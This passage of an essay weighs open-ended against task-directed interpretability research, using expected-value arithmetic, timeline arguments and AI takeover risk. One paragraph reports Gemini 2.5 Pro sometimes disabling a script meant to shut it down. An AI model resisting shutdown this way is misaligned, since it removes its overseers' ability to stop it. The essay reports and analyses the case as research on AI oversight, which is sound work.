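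Both sides want measurable progress, but they would measure different things. Gao wants increasingly strict tests of whether an explanation is complete. Google DeepMind would judge even ambitious work by what people can do with the explanation. The two measures can overlap, because some tasks also test understanding. For example, a team could try to find a hidden goal in a model, or predict which small change to a prompt will stop the model from deceiving people.

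In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), Yogesh doubts that researchers can pursue both aims for long. Working with a model's internals is slow and expensive, and pragmatic researchers must compete on some metric with people who ignore the internals and work faster. Research continues only if it wins on that metric, and eventually nobody asks separately whether it taught them anything. Yogesh's example is the natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into English. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given claim, and the text may describe reasoning that never happened, so Yogesh thinks the method fails as an explanation and may eventually fail as a safety tool.

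The example is too harsh, since those descriptions helped Anthropic find faulty training data for Claude Opus 4.6. Google DeepMind would also accept some of what Yogesh calls a trap. It tells researchers to try the easiest method first, whether or not that method involves internals. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, the team read the model's reasoning. The reasoning showed confusion, because Gemini couldn't both finish its maths problems and allow the shutdown. Once the prompt gave the shutdown priority, Gemini always complied.

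But Yogesh is right that testing methods against today's best alternative can lead researchers to drop ones that need more time. Google DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders after they performed worse than simpler methods, while Anthropic kept working on them and later used them to monitor training. If Anthropic had cut back too, it might not have had a tool good enough to use.

### A long shot against a surer project

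Suppose a researcher can choose between two projects. A long shot has a 2% chance of a result worth 100, and a task-directed project has a 50% chance of a result worth 3. Without a deadline, their expected values are

0.02 × 100 = 2 and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5,

so the long shot is better. Now suppose that the long shot, if it works, has an even chance of arriving in time, while the directed project always arrives in time. If late results are worthless, the long shot falls to 1 and loses. If late results keep half their value, it is worth

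2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1.5,

and the two projects tie. So the same deadline can reverse the choice or leave it open, depending on what understanding is worth when it comes late.

The 2% figure matters just as much. The table shows the probability of success the long shot needs to match the directed project.

| Chance that a success arrives in time | Late results are worthless | Late results keep half their value |
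|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 80% | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 7.5% | 2.5% |

Even a very tight deadline raises the required chance only from 1.5% to 2.5% if late results keep half their value, but to 7.5% if late results are worthless.

Nobody can tell a 1.5% chance of a breakthrough from a 3% chance by reading a research proposal, and past records don't help much. Of the 101 promising medical technologies described earlier, doctors came to use one extensively. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from well below 0.1% to about 5%, which covers nearly the whole table. The value of 100 is no easier to estimate, because saying exactly what a breakthrough would be worth requires already knowing a good deal about it.

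So a calculation like this is more useful for finding out why two people disagree than for choosing a project, which researchers can't do from it alone. Someone who says timelines are too short for long shots is probably also assuming that late results are nearly worthless, because otherwise the deadline makes a fairly modest difference.

### From one researcher to a field

Each researcher has to pick one project, but the field as a whole should usually do both kinds of work, because the first people on a line of research take the best questions and each additional person adds less.

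Suppose a field has 100 researchers, and quadrupling the number who do one kind of work only doubles its value. If *x* of them do open-ended work, the total is

*a*√*x* + *b*√(100 − *x*),

where *a* and *b* are the values of the two kinds of project. The total is highest when the numbers of researchers are in the ratio *a*² to *b*². With the expected values above, the field should have 64 people on open-ended work if there is no deadline and 50 if late results keep half their value. If late results are worthless, it should still have 31, even though the long shot is then worth a third less than the directed project.

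Square roots are just a convenient way to represent diminishing returns, and nobody has measured the real curve. If returns diminish more slowly, the field should put more people on the better kind of project. But the fact that one kind of project is more valuable is rarely a good reason for everyone to choose it.

This is also why Google DeepMind can advise the marginal researcher without saying how the whole field should be divided. If the two kinds of work are equally valuable but 80 of the 100 researchers do open-ended work, the next person adds about twice as much by joining the other 20. That advantage disappears once the numbers are equal. It seems to Google DeepMind that most of the field prefers curiosity-driven science, but it finds it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering in particular is overcrowded. If enough people have followed its advice since December 2025, the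 advice may already be out of date.

Researchers also have different strengths. In the example where late results are worthless, somebody with enough research taste to double the long shot's chance of success, from 2% to 4%, should choose it over the directed project. Most people can't know in advance whether they have that much taste. Google DeepMind sensibly suggests finding out by trying several short explorations, then switching to more focused work if none of them produces a result that survives a test. It often recommends that people early in their careers start with a tentative proxy task and change it as they learn. It also accepts that people tend to be more productive when the work excites them.

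AI agents may change which work people should do. Agents are already good at improving a score someone else has chosen, but much worse at deciding what is worth measuring. As they improve, they may be able to do in a week what a person does in a year of raising the score on a proxy task. This favours human work on choosing questions and designing tests. Some of that work is open-ended, but it also includes inventing good proxy tasks.

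### Which timelines should researchers plan for?

People often say that researchers should concentrate on short timelines, even if these aren't the most likely, because their work would do more good if timelines are short. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) examines this idea. *Leverage* is the expected impact of some effort if a given timeline turns out to be correct. Planners decide what to prepare for by multiplying each timeline's leverage by its probability.

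The note compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. In the earliest case, fewer people will have worked on the danger and the risk of an AI takeover is higher, so one person can make more of a difference. In the later cases, the field has more time to grow and understand the problem.

Forethought adds that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future is otherwise likely to go well. It estimates that a future in which takeover is prevented is worth about 30% to 50% more if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, mostly because very fast progress makes it easier for a handful of people to seize power. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore be worth as much as reducing it by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

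Forethought thinks that experienced people who can start immediately may well meet this condition. Funders probably don't, because they need time to build organisations and train researchers, so they should aim closer to 2035. Forethought tentatively favours even later dates for work on making the future better once people have avoided a takeover.

The authors rightly call all this rough. Their estimates for the value of the future in the 2027 case are 0.21 and 0.044, almost a factor of five apart. The ratios between dates are much closer, but they say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on a different day, could have put the short timeline first.

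A project can have leverage only in scenarios where it finishes in time or is still useful when late, and this matters more for open-ended interpretability. Suppose a directed project would reduce risk by 1.5 units if automation comes in 2027, but only 0.5 if it comes in 2035, because its methods would be somewhat outdated by then. An open-ended project would achieve nothing by 2027 but would reduce risk by 1 unit in 2035. If these are the only possible dates and both futures are equally valuable, the open-ended project is better when the chance of the early date is below 25%. If the 2035 future is worth 1.4 times as much, the threshold rises to 32%. Forethought's adjustment therefore helps open-ended work a little, but the probability of the early date matters much more.

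Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, thinks nobody should plan for a single date. He counts AI as transformative if it is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned. His median estimate for its arrival is 2038, with an 80% interval from three to 100 years away. He thinks a new book would take about five years to have much impact, and he sees about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will come first. A book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have with no deadline.

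Ord includes foundational research among the slow projects that can be worth starting. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it is still their best option about half the time after they account for AI timelines. He wants governments and academics to prepare more for early transformative AI, because the world will be least ready if it comes early. But he suspects that people who already specialise in AI risk may have focused too much on that case.

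He also points out that on longer timelines the AI itself will be less familiar. Nine years before he wrote, there were no large language models. A nine-year project should therefore aim at ideas and methods that don't depend on the details of current models. This is a reason not only against completely mapping one model's features, but also against many proxy tasks.

One commenter accepts the case for broad timelines but still thinks most people should focus on short ones. The commenter gives a 25% chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. If work that finishes too late is worthless, a five-year project keeps only half its expected value on these odds, compared with 80% on Ord's. The commenter also argues that planning for the near future is easier because less will have changed, and that work aimed at short timelines usually stays useful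 if timelines turn out to be long, more so than the reverse.

If this is right, task-directed work is partly a hedge. This is probably right for some interpretability work, since researchers who learn to audit models in 2027 will still have those skills in 2035. But Forethought warns that people can't postpone all long-timeline work without losing something. If nobody works on the basic concepts for eight years, very few people will know how to in 2035, which will matter unless AI systems have taken over the job by then.

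### Which premises lead to which split?

The case for putting almost all interpretability researchers on task-directed work depends on four premises. The critical decisions must come within about three years, understanding that arrives later must be nearly worthless, and the first dangerous systems must resemble current ones closely enough for today's proxy tasks to be informative. Returns to task-directed work must also not fall much as more people join. Someone who accepts the three-year timeline but thinks late results keep half their value should leave a substantial minority of researchers on open-ended work.

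A roughly even split makes sense for someone who is uncertain by a decade or more about when transformative AI will arrive, thinks late results keep a good part of their value, and has no strong view about which kind of work is better. They can also follow Google DeepMind's advice about the next researcher if they think too many people in the field currently do open-ended work.

The case for mostly open-ended work depends less on timelines than people tend to assume. It is strong for readers who agree with Gao that quick methods will fail on the systems that matter, who agree with Ngo that engineering is about as likely to do harm as good, or who want to know what thinking is and don't mind how long the answer takes. Long timelines alone don't make the case. Someone may expect AGI in 2050 but agree with Google DeepMind that research without feedback mostly wanders, and that reader should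 still want regular checks on exploratory projects.

Very short timelines don't rule out open-ended work. Someone could expect automated AI research in 2027 and still want people to develop basic ideas until then, so that automated researchers have good work to build on. But they would have to believe that automated researchers will exist before AI becomes dangerous, that companies will assign them to interpretability, and that they will do better by building on human work than by starting from scratch.
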